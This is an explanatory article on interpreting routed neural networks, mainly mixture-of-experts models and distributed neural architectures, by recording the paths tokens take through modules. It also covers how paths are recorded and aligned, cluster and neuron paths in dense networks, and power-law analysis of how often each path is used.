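# Interpreting neural networks through the paths their tokens take

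## Routed networks and the path of a token

Path analysis is a way of studying a neural network by recording which components each piece of the input passes through. It works only on routed networks, in which different pieces of the input take different routes. One word of a sentence might go through components 4, 9 and 2, while the next word goes through 4, 1 and 7. Those lists are the words' paths. A researcher can collect millions of paths, count how often each occurs, and look at what words with the same path have in common.

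In *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025) proposed tracing tokens' paths as a new method of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The paper also introduced a new type of network, developed at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, in which tokens' routes are less constrained than usual. Other groups have since studied paths in mixture-of-experts models, a more common kind of routed network and the basis of many current large language models. Both kinds of network share the same few basic components.

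### Tokens, patches and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into these tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or misspelt one breaks into several. Cowsik and colleagues used the tokeniser from OpenAI's GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

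An image network cuts each picture into small squares, called patches, and handles them much as a language model handles words. From here on, "token" means either a patch or a word. Cowsik and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches per image.

The network represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. The list has 384 numbers in the standard image model discussed below and 1,024 in the standard language model. At the start, it holds little more than the token itself and its position. Each layer revises it, and by the last layer of a language model, a token's hidden state contains enough information about the surrounding text for the model to predict the next token. The image networks in the paper average the final hidden states of all 196 patches and classify the picture from that average.

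A transformer, the standard design for both text and images, revises hidden states in a stack of blocks, each with two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the hidden state of "it" can include information from the noun it refers to. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Both parts add their result to the existing hidden state instead of replacing it. This arrangement, called a skip connection, matters for the arithmetic later on.

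Ordinary transformers are dense, meaning that every token goes through every block in the same order. ViT-Small, a standard image transformer, has 12 blocks, and a patch of empty sky and a patch of a bird's eye both pass through all 12. Since every patch takes the same path, from block 1 to block 12, the path reveals nothing about the patch.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model breaks this uniformity at one point in the block. It typically replaces the single MLP with several parallel MLPs, called experts, and adds a router that selects which experts process each token.

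The router is about as simple as a neural-network component can be. It has a matrix W with one row per expert. Multiplying W by the token's hidden state x gives one score per expert, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the notation of Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*:

p = softmax(Wx)

The layer keeps only the k experts with the highest probabilities, a rule that goes by the name of top-k routing. It runs those experts on the token and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability:

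y = Σ pᵢ Fᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here Fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose a layer has four experts and their scores for some token are 2, 1, 0.1 and −1. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. With k = 2, the layer runs only the first two experts and returns 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.23 times the second's.

The two weights in the example add up to only 0.87, so the output is somewhat small. Many recent models, including Mixtral and DeepSeek, therefore rescale the selected weights to add up to one (here 0.73 and 0.27), as ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain in *Mixture-of-Experts*. Each MoE layer has its own router, so two tokens from one sentence can go to different experts at any of these layers. The same word can also take different routes in different contexts, because the router uses the hidden state, which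 depends on context.

Routed networks are attractive because a model can hold many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but use only a fraction of them for each token, which saves computation. The larger model that Gu and colleagues trained has 16.2 billion parameters, of which 2.13 billion are active for any one token.

Routed networks are older than the transformer. Jacobs and colleagues proposed mixtures of experts (MoE) in 1991. In 2013, Bengio and colleagues studied the broader idea of conditional computation, in which the input determines which parts of a network run. Shazeer and colleagues combined the two in 2017 in a sparse MoE layer for machine translation, the direct ancestor of the MoE layers in today's language models.

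Routers can come to favour a few experts. Early in training, some experts happen to do slightly better, so the router sends them more tokens and they improve faster, while the others receive too few tokens to train well. The usual remedy is an extra penalty during training, called the load-balancing loss. Gu and colleagues give the common form as α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With 16 experts and perfectly even traffic, the penalty equals α. If one expert receives every token with probability one, it rises to 16α. ElKady and colleagues point out that the penalty pushes some tokens towards experts that are not their best match, and that too much of it erodes specialisation. It also makes routing harder to interpret, because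 part of the routing pattern will reflect the penalty rather than the task.

### Distributed neural architectures

An MoE model still sends every token through the same layers in the same order. The routers choose only among the experts inside each layer, and all tokens normally share the same attention. Cowsik and colleagues dropped these restrictions. Their distributed neural architecture (DNA) starts as an unordered pool of modules. In the main models, each module is a complete transformer block with its own attention and MLP. A token can visit the modules in any order, return to one, or skip some. They trace the idea to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* (1986), which describes many simple parts that specialise and learn to work together.

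The computation proceeds in steps, and each step has one router:

1. The router computes a probability for every module from a token's hidden state and picks the top k. Cowsik and colleagues tried k = 1 and k = 2.
2. Each module runs on the tokens it has received.
3. The network collects the revised hidden states and passes them to the router of the next step.

Each step has a single router. Router 5 handles every token at step 5, wherever the token was at step 4, and its only input is the hidden state. The paper describes giving each module its own router as more natural for a distributed network, but using one router per step simplified training and engineering.

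The rule for updating a hidden state needs some care. Each module already contains a skip connection, so its output is the old hidden state plus some change. If the network added the full outputs of two modules to the old hidden state, it would count the old state three times, and the numbers would grow at every step. Cowsik and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the old state from each module's output first. In simplified notation, the update is:

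new h = h + Σ wᵢ (Mᵢ(h) − h), summed over the k chosen modules

Here h is the token's hidden state, Mᵢ(h) is the output of module i for that token, and wᵢ is the weight the router gives the module. The difference in brackets is the change the module makes. With one module and a weight of 0.6, the hidden state moves 60% of the way from h to the module's output.

Routing whole blocks also changes which tokens can attend to each other. In a dense transformer, a token can attend to all the others (in a language model, all the earlier ones). In a DNA, each module computes attention only among the tokens that the router sends to it at that step. A token's path therefore determines both which parameters process it and which other tokens it can exchange information with, while an expert path in a standard MoE model determines only the parameters. In the language models, the router routes each token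 separately, so information about later tokens can't leak into earlier ones.

Three further design choices affect how to read the paths.

The first layers have no router. Every token passes through the same one or two fixed modules, which the paper calls the backbone, because training went much better with them. Paths can therefore differ only after the backbone.

Some models also include identity modules, which return the hidden state unchanged, so a token sent to one effectively skips a step. Ordinary training would do little to favor these modules, so the models' developers adjust the routing to reach a target rate of skipping.

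Finally, Cowsik and colleagues deliberately left out a load-balancing term to see what structure the networks would develop if the task alone shaped the routing. The collapse that MoE engineers worry about did not happen. Some modules carried much more traffic than others, but few went completely unused. The authors suggest that this may be because their models are not very sparse, so the result may not hold for a model with hundreds of experts per layer.

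### One token's path through a toy network

Take a DNA with four modules, three steps and top-1 routing, and give it the four tokens "The", "cat", "sat" and the full stop. Suppose the routers make these choices:

| Token | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | module 2 | module 1 | module 4 | [2, 1, 4] |
| cat | module 3 | module 1 | module 3 | [3, 1, 3] |
| sat | module 3 | module 4 | module 1 | [3, 4, 1] |
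| . | module 2 | module 1 | module 4 | [2, 1, 4] |

In this example, the hidden state of "cat" is just two numbers, (1, 0). At step 1 the router gives the four modules probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so "cat" goes to module 3. The word "sat" goes there too, but "cat" cannot attend to it because it comes later in the sentence. If module 3 returns (2, 1), the change is (1, 1). With a weight of 0.6, the new hidden state is (1.6, 0.6).

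The router at step 2 uses these new numbers to pick module 1. "The" is also there, and this time "cat" can use information from it. At step 3, the router sends "cat" alone back to module 3. The path of "cat" is therefore [3, 1, 3].

Both 3s in that path refer to the same DNA module, with the same parameters. A stack of MoE layers could not produce a path that returns to a module in this way, because expert 3 of the first layer and expert 3 of the third layer are different components that happen to share a number. "The" and the full stop have identical paths, although their hidden states differ throughout. Grouping tokens by path puts these two together, and whether such groups are meaningful is an empirical question.

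### The trained models and their accuracy

Most of the path analysis in the paper concerns two top-1 models. The vision model has 18 modules, 11 routers and one backbone layer, and each patch goes through 12 blocks, as many as in ViT-Small. Cowsik and colleagues trained it for 300 passes over ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The language model has 36 modules, 22 routers and two backbone layers, and each token goes through 24 blocks, as many as in GPT-2 medium. They trained it on about 21 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

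Even in the smaller model, 11 choices among 18 modules allow about 64 trillion possible paths. The trained vision model leaves most of these paths unused, since its choices before the sixth router hardly depend on the patch. The paper describes the result as a dense foundation that later splits into sparse branches.

A path would be of limited interest if the network it came from did not work. Cowsik and colleagues compared each DNA with a dense network of similar size, taking the best run of each:

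| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small (dense) | 22 million | 22 million | 79.8% accuracy |
| Vision DNA, top-1 | 34 million | 22 million | 79.1% accuracy |
| Vision DNA, top-2 | 18 million | 18 million | 78.8% accuracy |
| GPT-2 medium (dense) | 406 million | 406 million | loss 2.720 |
| Language DNA, top-1 | 583 million | 406 million | loss 2.754 |
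| Language DNA, top-2 | 603 million | 433 million | loss 2.674 |

Accuracy is the share of ImageNet validation images that the model classifies correctly. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of unseen text. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives a loss of 10.825. A loss of 2.720 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 15.2 equally likely tokens, compared with 15.7 for the top-1 DNA and 14.5 for the top-2 DNA.

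The paper calls its models competitive with the dense baselines, which seems fair on these figures, if a little generous to the top-1 models. Both of these do slightly worse than the dense network while storing considerably more parameters. The gap is wider on some tests. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply a missing word from a long passage, the top-1 language DNA scores 28.7%, compared with 33.8% for GPT-2 medium. The top-2 model matches GPT-2 medium at 34.0% and has a better overall loss, though it uses somewhat more active parameters.

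Skipping worked less well in language. A top-2 DNA that aimed to skip 30% of its computation reached a loss of 2.784 and scored 23.8% on LAMBADA, while a GPT-2 with 30% fewer layers reached 2.772 and scored 31.4%. On this evidence, removing layers is a better way to reduce a language model's computation. All the DNAs also ran slower and used more memory than their dense counterparts, which the authors attribute mainly to unoptimised code.

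They also tried pools in which attention and MLPs were separate modules. The top-1 language model improved to 2.708, better than GPT-2 medium, but the top-1 vision model fell to 76.4%. The networks could apply the modules in any order. They used more attention in early steps and more MLPs in later ones, and did not reproduce the standard transformer block.

These are small models by current standards, and Cowsik and colleagues say the language models are far too small to absorb their training data. Their accuracy is probably good enough for path analysis, because the networks do their tasks about as well as ordinary networks of the same size, so the paths come from working models. The case for replacing dense transformers with DNAs is much weaker, and Cowsik and colleagues do not argue strongly for it. A third-party index lists *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* as a rejected submission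 to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, though the conference's own record would be more reliable.

### Why researchers study paths

Interpretability research has mostly looked at attention patterns and at activations, which are the continuous values a network computes as it runs. For one token, the hidden states at the 22 routed steps of the top-1 language DNA contain 22 × 1,024 = 22,528 numbers, and the researcher has to decide which directions or thresholds in them are meaningful. The path of the same token is 22 whole numbers between 1 and 36. The network has to make these routing choices to run, so researchers can save them with a few lines of code, without training a second model to extract them.

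Cowsik and colleagues centre their proposal on the idea that routing is a mechanism one can analyse independently of activations. They found that path frequencies follow a power law and that tokens on the same path often share a feature people can recognise. They claim "proof-of-principle" success at interpretability and at varying the amount of computation per token, but only some indications of modularity.

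Their closing suggestions include applying the method to MoE models, where it could matter most, since hardly anyone uses DNAs. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, note that the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures on Artificial Analysis, a website that benchmarks AI models, were all MoEs. MoEs also interest them for a mathematical reason, because the router is linear and one can therefore calculate exactly which part of a hidden state affects the choice of expert. Gu and colleagues study paths for engineering reasons. They define an expert path as the sequence of experts that a token uses across all layers, and ask whether a model trains better when its design restricts the possible sequences.

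If a model's weights are public, researchers can usually record which experts each token uses. Before fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni, a model that handles text, audio and video, ElKady and colleagues logged which of the 128 experts in each of its 48 layers the different kinds of token used. They summarised the log layer by layer and did not join the choices into paths, but they could have done so without further measurement by keeping each token's choices together.

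The log omits the probability behind each choice. It records "3" whether the router gave module 3 a probability of 0.95 or only 0.30, just ahead of module 8 at 0.29. In the second case, a tiny change to the hidden state could have put the token on a different path.

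## Recording paths and deciding which ones count as the same

To record paths, a researcher runs a trained network on text or images that were not in its training data and saves the module or expert that each router selects for each token. Cowsik and colleagues used the validation sets of ImageNet and FineWeb-Edu. Gu and colleagues ran 7.18 million tokens of text through a language model with 24 MoE layers of 16 experts each. At one byte per choice, the log of that run would take about 172 megabytes.

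The choices for one token, in order, form a tuple such as [3, 1, 3]. A program counts the tuples in a hash table, which uses each distinct tuple as a key and can find its count without searching through all the entries. The count for a new tuple starts at 1, and each repeat adds 1. For the toy sentence in the previous section, the table would end with a count of 2 for [2, 1, 4] and a count of 1 for both [3, 1, 3] and [3, 4, 1]. Dividing a count by the total number of tokens gives the path's frequency. The table stores only paths that occur, so the method works even when the number of possible paths is extremely large.

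The counting is mechanical, but choosing what goes into the tuple takes judgement. Two tokens can share a path under one reasonable definition but not under another.

### Paths and ribbons

With top-1 routing, a token visits one module per step. Cowsik and colleagues define its path as a list of integers:

path = [i₁, i₂, …, i_S]

Here i₁ is the number of the module at step 1, and S is the number of routed steps. With k above 1, the token visits several modules at each step, and they call the resulting list a ribbon:

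ribbon = [τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_S]

Each τ is now a k-tuple, the set of k module numbers for that step. A top-2 ribbon over three steps might be [(2, 5), (1, 4), (4, 5)]. Taking one module from each pair gives one of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, from [2, 1, 4] to [5, 4, 5].

With top-k routing over S steps, a ribbon contains k^S paths. The top-2 vision DNA has 11 routed steps, so each patch follows 2¹¹ = 2,048 paths. The top-2 language DNA has 24, so each token follows 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. Cowsik and colleagues note that these paths could be weighted by their routing probabilities, but they consider the whole approach too resource-intensive even for k = 2.

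The alternative is to use the ribbon itself as the key. This takes little compute, but two tokens then match only if they share both modules at every step. The 24 modules of the top-2 vision DNA form 276 different pairs, so there are 276¹¹ (about 7 × 10²⁶) possible ribbons, compared with 24¹¹ (about 1.5 × 10¹⁵) possible paths. It also makes sense to sort each pair first. Otherwise (3, 8) and (8, 3) count as different, even though the network adds up the same two outputs and only the weights differ.

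A model can have several identity modules, which let a token skip a step, and each has its own number. If modules 20 and 21 are both identity modules, the paths [4, 20, 7] and [4, 21, 7] describe the same computation. Giving all identity modules the same label keeps tokens that take these paths in one group.

Most work on MoE models avoids ribbons by recording only the expert with the highest score. Gu and colleagues trained their smaller model with top-4 routing and their larger one with top-6, but define paths by the top-1 expert, because this gives every token a single path. That leaves out three of the four active experts at each layer, or five of the six. Suppose three tokens select these experts at some layer, in order of score:

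| Token | Selected experts | Recorded expert |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 8, 11, 14 | 3 |
| B | 8, 3, 11, 14 | 8 |
| C | 3, 1, 5, 9 | 3 |

The log groups A with C, although they share only one of four experts. It separates A from B, which go through the same experts. If A's scores for experts 3 and 8 are nearly equal, the difference between A and B could be negligible.

Ye and colleagues also record only the top-1 expert at each layer. Their main path analysis uses gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that activates 4 of 32 experts per layer, and they also draw paths for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 8 of 128. Recording the full set of active experts would be a poor fix because very few tokens would have matching paths. With 16 experts, there are 1,820 possible sets of four at each layer, and tokens would have to match over 24 layers. Counting tokens by top-1 path is defensible, but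 the path is a weak basis for claims about everything that processed a token because it leaves out the other active experts.

### Full depth or a band of layers

A path can cover every routed layer or only some of them. Ye and colleagues use layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, nine of its 24 layers. The number of possible paths is the number of choices per step raised to the number of steps:

| Model and range | Choices per step | Steps | Possible paths |
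|---|---|---|---|
| Vision DNA, top-1 | 18 | 11 | 18¹¹ ≈ 6 × 10¹³ |
| Language DNA, top-1 | 36 | 22 | 36²² ≈ 2 × 10³⁴ |
| Smaller model of Gu and colleagues | 16 | 24 | 16²⁴ ≈ 10²⁹ |
| gpt-oss-20b, layers 8 to 16 | 32 | 9 | 32⁹ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹³ |

All 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b would allow 32²⁴ paths, or about 10³⁶. Using only the band cuts this number drastically, but the possible paths still outnumber the roughly 10 million tokens that Ye and colleagues collected by 3.5 million to one.

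These totals can be misleading because the vision DNA's first five routers hardly distinguish between patches. Most of the variation comes from the last six steps, which allow 18⁶ (about 34 million) combinations.

Gu and colleagues stress that tokens use only a small fraction of the possible paths. This is unavoidable, because 7.18 million tokens can take at most 7.18 million of the 10²⁹ paths. With standard routing, the tokens in their sample took 6,263,708 different paths, an average of 1.15 tokens per path. Even if every repeated path had occurred only twice, about 5.35 million paths would have occurred once. At least 74% of the tokens therefore had a path that no other token in the sample shared, so there is no group to interpret for those tokens.

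Comparing paths over a shorter band of layers produces larger groups. Tokens with the same full path always have the same path within a band, so cutting layers can merge groups but never split them. The drawback is that tokens whose paths differ only outside the band end up in the same group.

Ye and colleagues chose the middle layers, 8 to 16, because they had found that the part of the hidden state that the router can read contains the least information there about a token's language, identity and position. This makes those layers a good place to look for groups based on meaning. It also biases the result toward such groups, and the findings may not hold for paths through the whole model.

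### Matching expert labels between layers

In a DNA, a path such as [3, 3, 3] means that the token stayed with one expert, but in an MoE model it doesn't, because the expert numbers are arbitrary.

Before measuring whether tokens stay with "the same" expert, Gu and colleagues renumber the experts. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they build a co-occurrence matrix C, in which the entry Cᵢⱼ counts the tokens that use expert i in the first layer and expert j in the second. (With top-4 routing, a token adds 1 to all 16 combinations of its experts.) Here is an invented example with three experts per layer, top-1 routing and 100 tokens:

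| | Layer 2, expert 1 | Layer 2, expert 2 | Layer 2, expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, expert 1 | 2 | 25 | 13 |
| Layer 1, expert 2 | 3 | 24 | 3 |
| Layer 1, expert 3 | 20 | 6 | 4 |

With the original numbers, 2 + 24 + 4 = 30 tokens fall on the diagonal, which means they keep the same expert number in both layers. The task is to pair each expert in layer 1 with its own expert in layer 2 so that as many tokens as possible go through both experts in a pair.

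The best matching pairs expert 1 with expert 3 (13 tokens), expert 2 with expert 2 (24), and expert 3 with expert 1 (20), for a total of 57. Swapping the numbers 1 and 3 in layer 2 therefore raises agreement from 30% to 57%. Starting with the largest entry would give a total of only 48, because it pairs expert 1 with expert 2 (25) and expert 3 with expert 1 (20), which leaves expert 2 with expert 3 (3).

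There are only six ways to match three experts in one layer with three in the next, few enough to check by hand, but about 2 × 10¹³ ways to match sixteen with sixteen. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best matching without trying them all. Gu and colleagues apply it to layers 1 and 2, then to layers 2 and 3 using the new expert numbers, and so on through the model.

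After this alignment, tokens in the paper's standard model keep the same top-1 expert number between consecutive layers 62% of the time. The figure is 85.6% in the variant where blocks of four layers share a router. It would be about 6% if the 16 experts received equal traffic and expert choices at neighbouring layers were independent. The 62% is surprising because, in the paper's informal derivation, the choices of separate routers at neighbouring layers are nearly independent. The derivation relies on routers starting out independent and staying so for some time in training, and the trained model has evidently moved well away from that state.

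Gu and colleagues also compare whole sets of active experts using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. The sets {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 7} share three of five experts, so their similarity is 0.6. The average similarity between neighbouring layers is about 48% for the standard model and 79% for the variant. A third measure counts how many consecutive layers a token keeps the same aligned number.

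All these measures need alignment because they compare expert numbers from different layers. The same is true of any measure of how concentrated one token's expert use is across layers. Path counts, frequency rankings and routing entropy do not need alignment, because renumbering the experts in a layer changes every path in the same way. Suppose two tokens have the path [1, 3] and a third has [2, 3]. If we swap the numbers of experts 1 and 3 in layer 2, the paths become [1, 1] and [2, 1], but the first two tokens still share a path and the third still has its own.

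Two experts that share a number after alignment have many tokens passing from one to the other, but they may still do quite different work.

### Drawing the paths

The arbitrary expert numbers also make diagrams hard to read. A natural way to draw paths is to give each layer a column of dots, one per expert, and connect the dots each token visits in turn. With the original numbering, the lines cross so often that even well-organised routing looks disordered. Ye and colleagues suspect this is a main reason few people have studied paths across many layers.

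A layout method based on the work of Sugiyama and colleagues (1981) reorders the dots. Experts start in order of overall use. The method then sweeps forwards and backwards through the layers, moving each expert to the average height of the experts it exchanges tokens with, weighted by the number of tokens. One pass in each direction is enough for a stable picture.

Ye and colleagues used this layout to compare 500 paths of the colon in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a panel for each of three uses: in Python type annotations, before a list and in times of day. They computed one layout from all the tokens and used it for all three panels. If each panel had its own layout, a difference between two panels could have come from the layout alone.

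Cowsik and colleagues draw a similar diagram for DNAs, with a column of circles for each step. Each circle represents a module that tokens use at that step, and its size shows how often they use it. Since the pool of modules is the same at every step, every column can list them in the same order.

*MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025), an open-source toolkit for building MoE models out of existing language models, includes an interactive viewer for reading individual texts. The viewer colours each token by its dominant expert, the one with the highest average routing weight, and can show the weights for one layer or averaged over many. Averaging across layers makes sense here because each expert number refers to the same source model at every layer. In the paper's example, one expert comes from a model trained on Egyptian Arabic in Arabic script and another from a model trained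 on the same dialect in Latin script. In an ordinary MoE, the average would combine unrelated experts that happen to share a number. Averaging also discards the order in which a token uses experts, so a token that uses expert 1 in the first half of the model and expert 2 in the second half can look the same as a token that does the reverse.

### Constructing paths in dense networks

A dense network has no routing choices to log, so researchers have to construct paths from its activations. They can do this in at least two quite different ways.

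Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, run training images through a trained network and save the activations at several layers. They divide each layer's activations into K clusters using k-means, a common clustering algorithm. At each of these layers, a new image gets the number of the cluster whose centre is nearest to its activations. These numbers form the image's path, such as 2→5→1. The path describes the whole image, whereas a DNA gives each patch its own path.

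The analyst chooses both the layers and K. Kroeger and Bindschaedler try several values of K and keep the smallest one above which the paths predict the network's output hardly any better. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, they chose three blocks with 20 clusters each and the final classification layer with 100. This allows 20 × 20 × 20 × 100 = 800,000 paths, of which 28,712 occurred.

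They evaluate the paths with four measures:

- Complexity is the number of possible paths, the product of the cluster counts.
- Weighted purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class on their path.
- Faithfulness is how often a separate classifier, given only the path, predicts the same output as the network.
- Path agreement is the share of layers at which an image stays in the same cluster after a disturbance such as added noise.

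In one test they knew the right answer in advance. They trained a small network to tell cats from dogs, but gave most cat pictures a red square and most dog pictures a blue one. The network learned the colours, and its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54% when the colours were assigned at random. Three cluster paths covered 9,997 of 10,000 images: one almost entirely for blue squares, one almost entirely for red, and one for a mixture of colours. Purity fell from 0.96 to 0.54 along with the accuracy. The method found the shortcut, although one this dominant is easy to find.

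Faithfulness was lower for a network that classifies hair colour. With five clusters in the final layer, that layer alone predicted 71% of the network's outputs, and the full path predicted 81%. The full path's figure rose to about 90% with 15 final-layer clusters, then levelled off. Much of this increase came from describing the final layer more finely, close to where the network produces its answer. The earlier layers also contribute, since paths without any clustering of the final layer still predicted 78%.

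A high score here means the path contains information about the output, but it doesn't show that the network uses the clusters. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their evidence as correlational. They also point out that clustering discards distances, so two images on opposite sides of a cluster boundary get different numbers no matter how similar their activations are.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, build a path from individual neurons, one from the MLP of each layer. They look for the neurons that together contribute most to the probability of the correct class. To score a set of neurons, they scale its values from zero up to their actual level in 20 steps and track how sensitive the probability is to each neuron along the way:

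score = Σₙ wₙ · ∫₀¹ Σₗ ∂F(αw₁, …, αw_N)/∂wₗ dα

Here w₁ to w_N are the values of the selected neurons, F is the probability of the correct class, and α runs from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies the sum of the values by the sum of the sensitivities, so the result is not a change in probability. On the largest model it averages 1.0086, while a probability can change by at most 1.

Testing every possible path is infeasible. ViT-B-16, one of the models in the study, has 12 layers with 3,072 such neurons each, which gives about 7 × 10⁴¹ paths. The search therefore goes layer by layer. It tries every neuron in the first layer and keeps the one with the highest score, then tries every neuron in the second layer together with that one, and so on. This takes 36,864 trials, but it can miss the best combination because it never revisits an earlier choice.

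When Wang and colleagues set the 12 neurons on each image's path to zero, ViT-B-16's accuracy falls by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for an earlier path method. Zeroing the most active neuron in each layer has almost no effect. In MAE-B-16, a model of similar design with different pretraining, zeroing the path neurons lowers accuracy by 26.5 points. Doubling the path neurons' values instead raises accuracy by 2.0 points in ViT-B-16, though this gain is less impressive because the search already used the correct label.

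Such interventions are stronger evidence than prediction from clusters because they show that the selected neurons affect the output. The study counts how often each neuron appears on the paths of each class, rather than grouping images by identical neuron paths. These counts are more similar between classes with related meanings.

Both kinds of path are descriptions that the analyst imposes on the network. Changing K from 20 to 21 can give an image a new cluster path even though the network's computation stays the same. The neuron path depends on what Wang and colleagues call a "user-defined criterion", and their three criteria can give three different paths for the same image in the same network. Whichever path the analyst selects, all 3,072 neurons in each layer still run. In a routed network, by contrast, the logged choice determined which parameters processed the token, and the modules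 that the router did not select did not process it.

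## Measuring how often each path is used

Counting the paths of a few million tokens can produce a table with millions of rows, most with tiny counts. Researchers have summarised such tables by plotting frequency against rank, by reporting the share of tokens on the most common paths, and by computing the entropy of the distribution. All three results depend on how many tokens were counted.

### Rank-frequency plots

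To draw a rank-frequency plot, sort the paths from most to least common and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each path becomes a point, with its rank on the horizontal axis and its frequency on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so the distance from rank 1 to rank 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. (Cowsik and colleagues start numbering at 0, so the path they call rank 8 is the ninth most common.)

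A power law is a straight line on this plot. Its formula is

f(r) = C · r^(−a)

Here f(r) is the frequency of the path at rank r, and C is the frequency of the most common path. Taking logarithms gives log f = log C − a log r, a line with slope −a. With a slope of −1, the path at rank 10 is a tenth as common as the path at rank 1, and the path at rank 100 is a hundredth as common. With a slope of −1.2, these fractions are about 1/16 and 1/251.

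That difference in slope has a large effect on how concentrated tokens are in the most used paths. Suppose a model uses a million paths whose frequencies follow a power law exactly. With a slope of −1, the top path carries 7% of all tokens and the top ten carry 20%. With a slope of −1.2, the shares are 19% and 47%.

Statisticians usually describe a power law by a different exponent, that of the distribution of frequencies (how many paths have a frequency close to a given value f). This exponent can be derived from a, because a path's rank is the number of paths that are at least as common. Solving the formula above for r gives r = (C/f)^(1/a), so the number of paths with frequency f or higher is proportional to f^(−1/a). The density of paths around f is the rate at which this number falls as f grows, which differentiation shows is proportional to f^−(1 + 1/a).

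A slope of −1 therefore corresponds to an exponent of 2, and a slope of −1.2 to an exponent of about 1.83. A steeper line means a smaller exponent, so anyone who confuses the slope with the exponent will get a comparison between models backwards.

### The slopes of trained DNAs

Cowsik and colleagues report a slope of −1.2 for the top-1 language DNA. They say the trained vision model's paths follow a power law too, but do not state its slope in words. They write that an untrained model "also" follows a power law with exponent −1, which may mean the trained vision model has about the same slope.

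The paper contrasts this unevenness with dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each training step. Dropout uses its many possible subnetworks about equally often, while a routed network uses some paths much more often than others. Untrained networks also produce power laws, so a power law alone is not evidence of learning.

The paper's lists of example tokens allow a rough check of the slope. For common paths, the lists stop at about 30 tokens in one figure and a hundred or so in another. For rare paths, both figures show the same number of tokens (19 at rank 65,536 and 8 at rank 131,072), so these lists are probably complete. Counting the tokens for three of the language models gives:

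| Language model | Rank 32,768 | Rank 65,536 | Rank 131,072 | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1, whole transformer blocks | 44 | 19 | 8 | −1.2 |
| Top-1, separate attention and MLPs | 51 | 26 | 13 | −1.0 |
| Top-2, separate attention and MLPs (ribbons) | 9 | 6 | 4 | −0.6 |

In the top row, the count falls by a factor of 5.5 while the rank grows by a factor of 4, and log 5.5 / log 4 ≈ 1.2, which matches the reported slope of −1.2. The other rows suggest that this slope is not a general property of language DNAs. Ribbons have a much flatter distribution, as expected with so many possible combinations. These slopes are approximate because they are calculated from small whole numbers over a narrow range of ranks.

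The lists also show where there is too little data to compare how often ribbons occur. In the table's top-2 model, the ribbon at rank 2,097,152 has a single token, and the ranking continues to at least rank 16,777,216, so more than 14 million ribbons occurred exactly once. The plot is flat in this region because every ribbon in the table has a count of at least one, although their true frequencies may differ enormously.

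### Testing for a power law

Many curves look straight on logarithmic axes, at least over a limited range. Sorting paths by their counts also produces a declining curve, even when every path is equally likely. If a million tokens were assigned at random to a million such paths, a few paths would receive about eight tokens and over a third would receive none.

A common way to measure the slope is a least-squares fit, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warn that such methods can produce substantially wrong estimates. Even an accurate estimate doesn't show whether the data follow a power law. With path data, an unweighted fit also depends mostly on the rarest paths, whose frequencies are the least certain, because nine-tenths of the first million ranks lie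 beyond rank 100,000.

The alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For continuous data, the estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

where the xᵢ are the n values at or above a lower cut-off x_min. Suppose four paths have counts of 10, 20, 40 and 80, and the cut-off is 10. The logarithms of the ratios are 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which add up to 4.16. The estimate is then 1 + 4/4.16 ≈ 1.96, equivalent to a slope of about −1.04 on the rank-frequency plot. Real path counts are whole numbers and need a discrete version of the formula, which a computer can solve numerically.

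The cut-off is there because, as Clauset and colleagues point out, few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. With paths, it also removes the flat tail of counts of one or two. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) adapts their framework to data that come in ranges, such as "10 to 19 tokens". The procedure has four parts:

1. Fit the power law by maximum likelihood.
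2. Find the smallest value above which the power law holds.
3. Test whether the fit is plausible. Clauset and colleagues use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and of the fitted law.
4. Compare the power law with other heavy-tailed distributions, using a likelihood ratio. If the logarithm of the ratio is significantly different from zero, its sign shows which distribution fits better. If not, the data cannot separate them.

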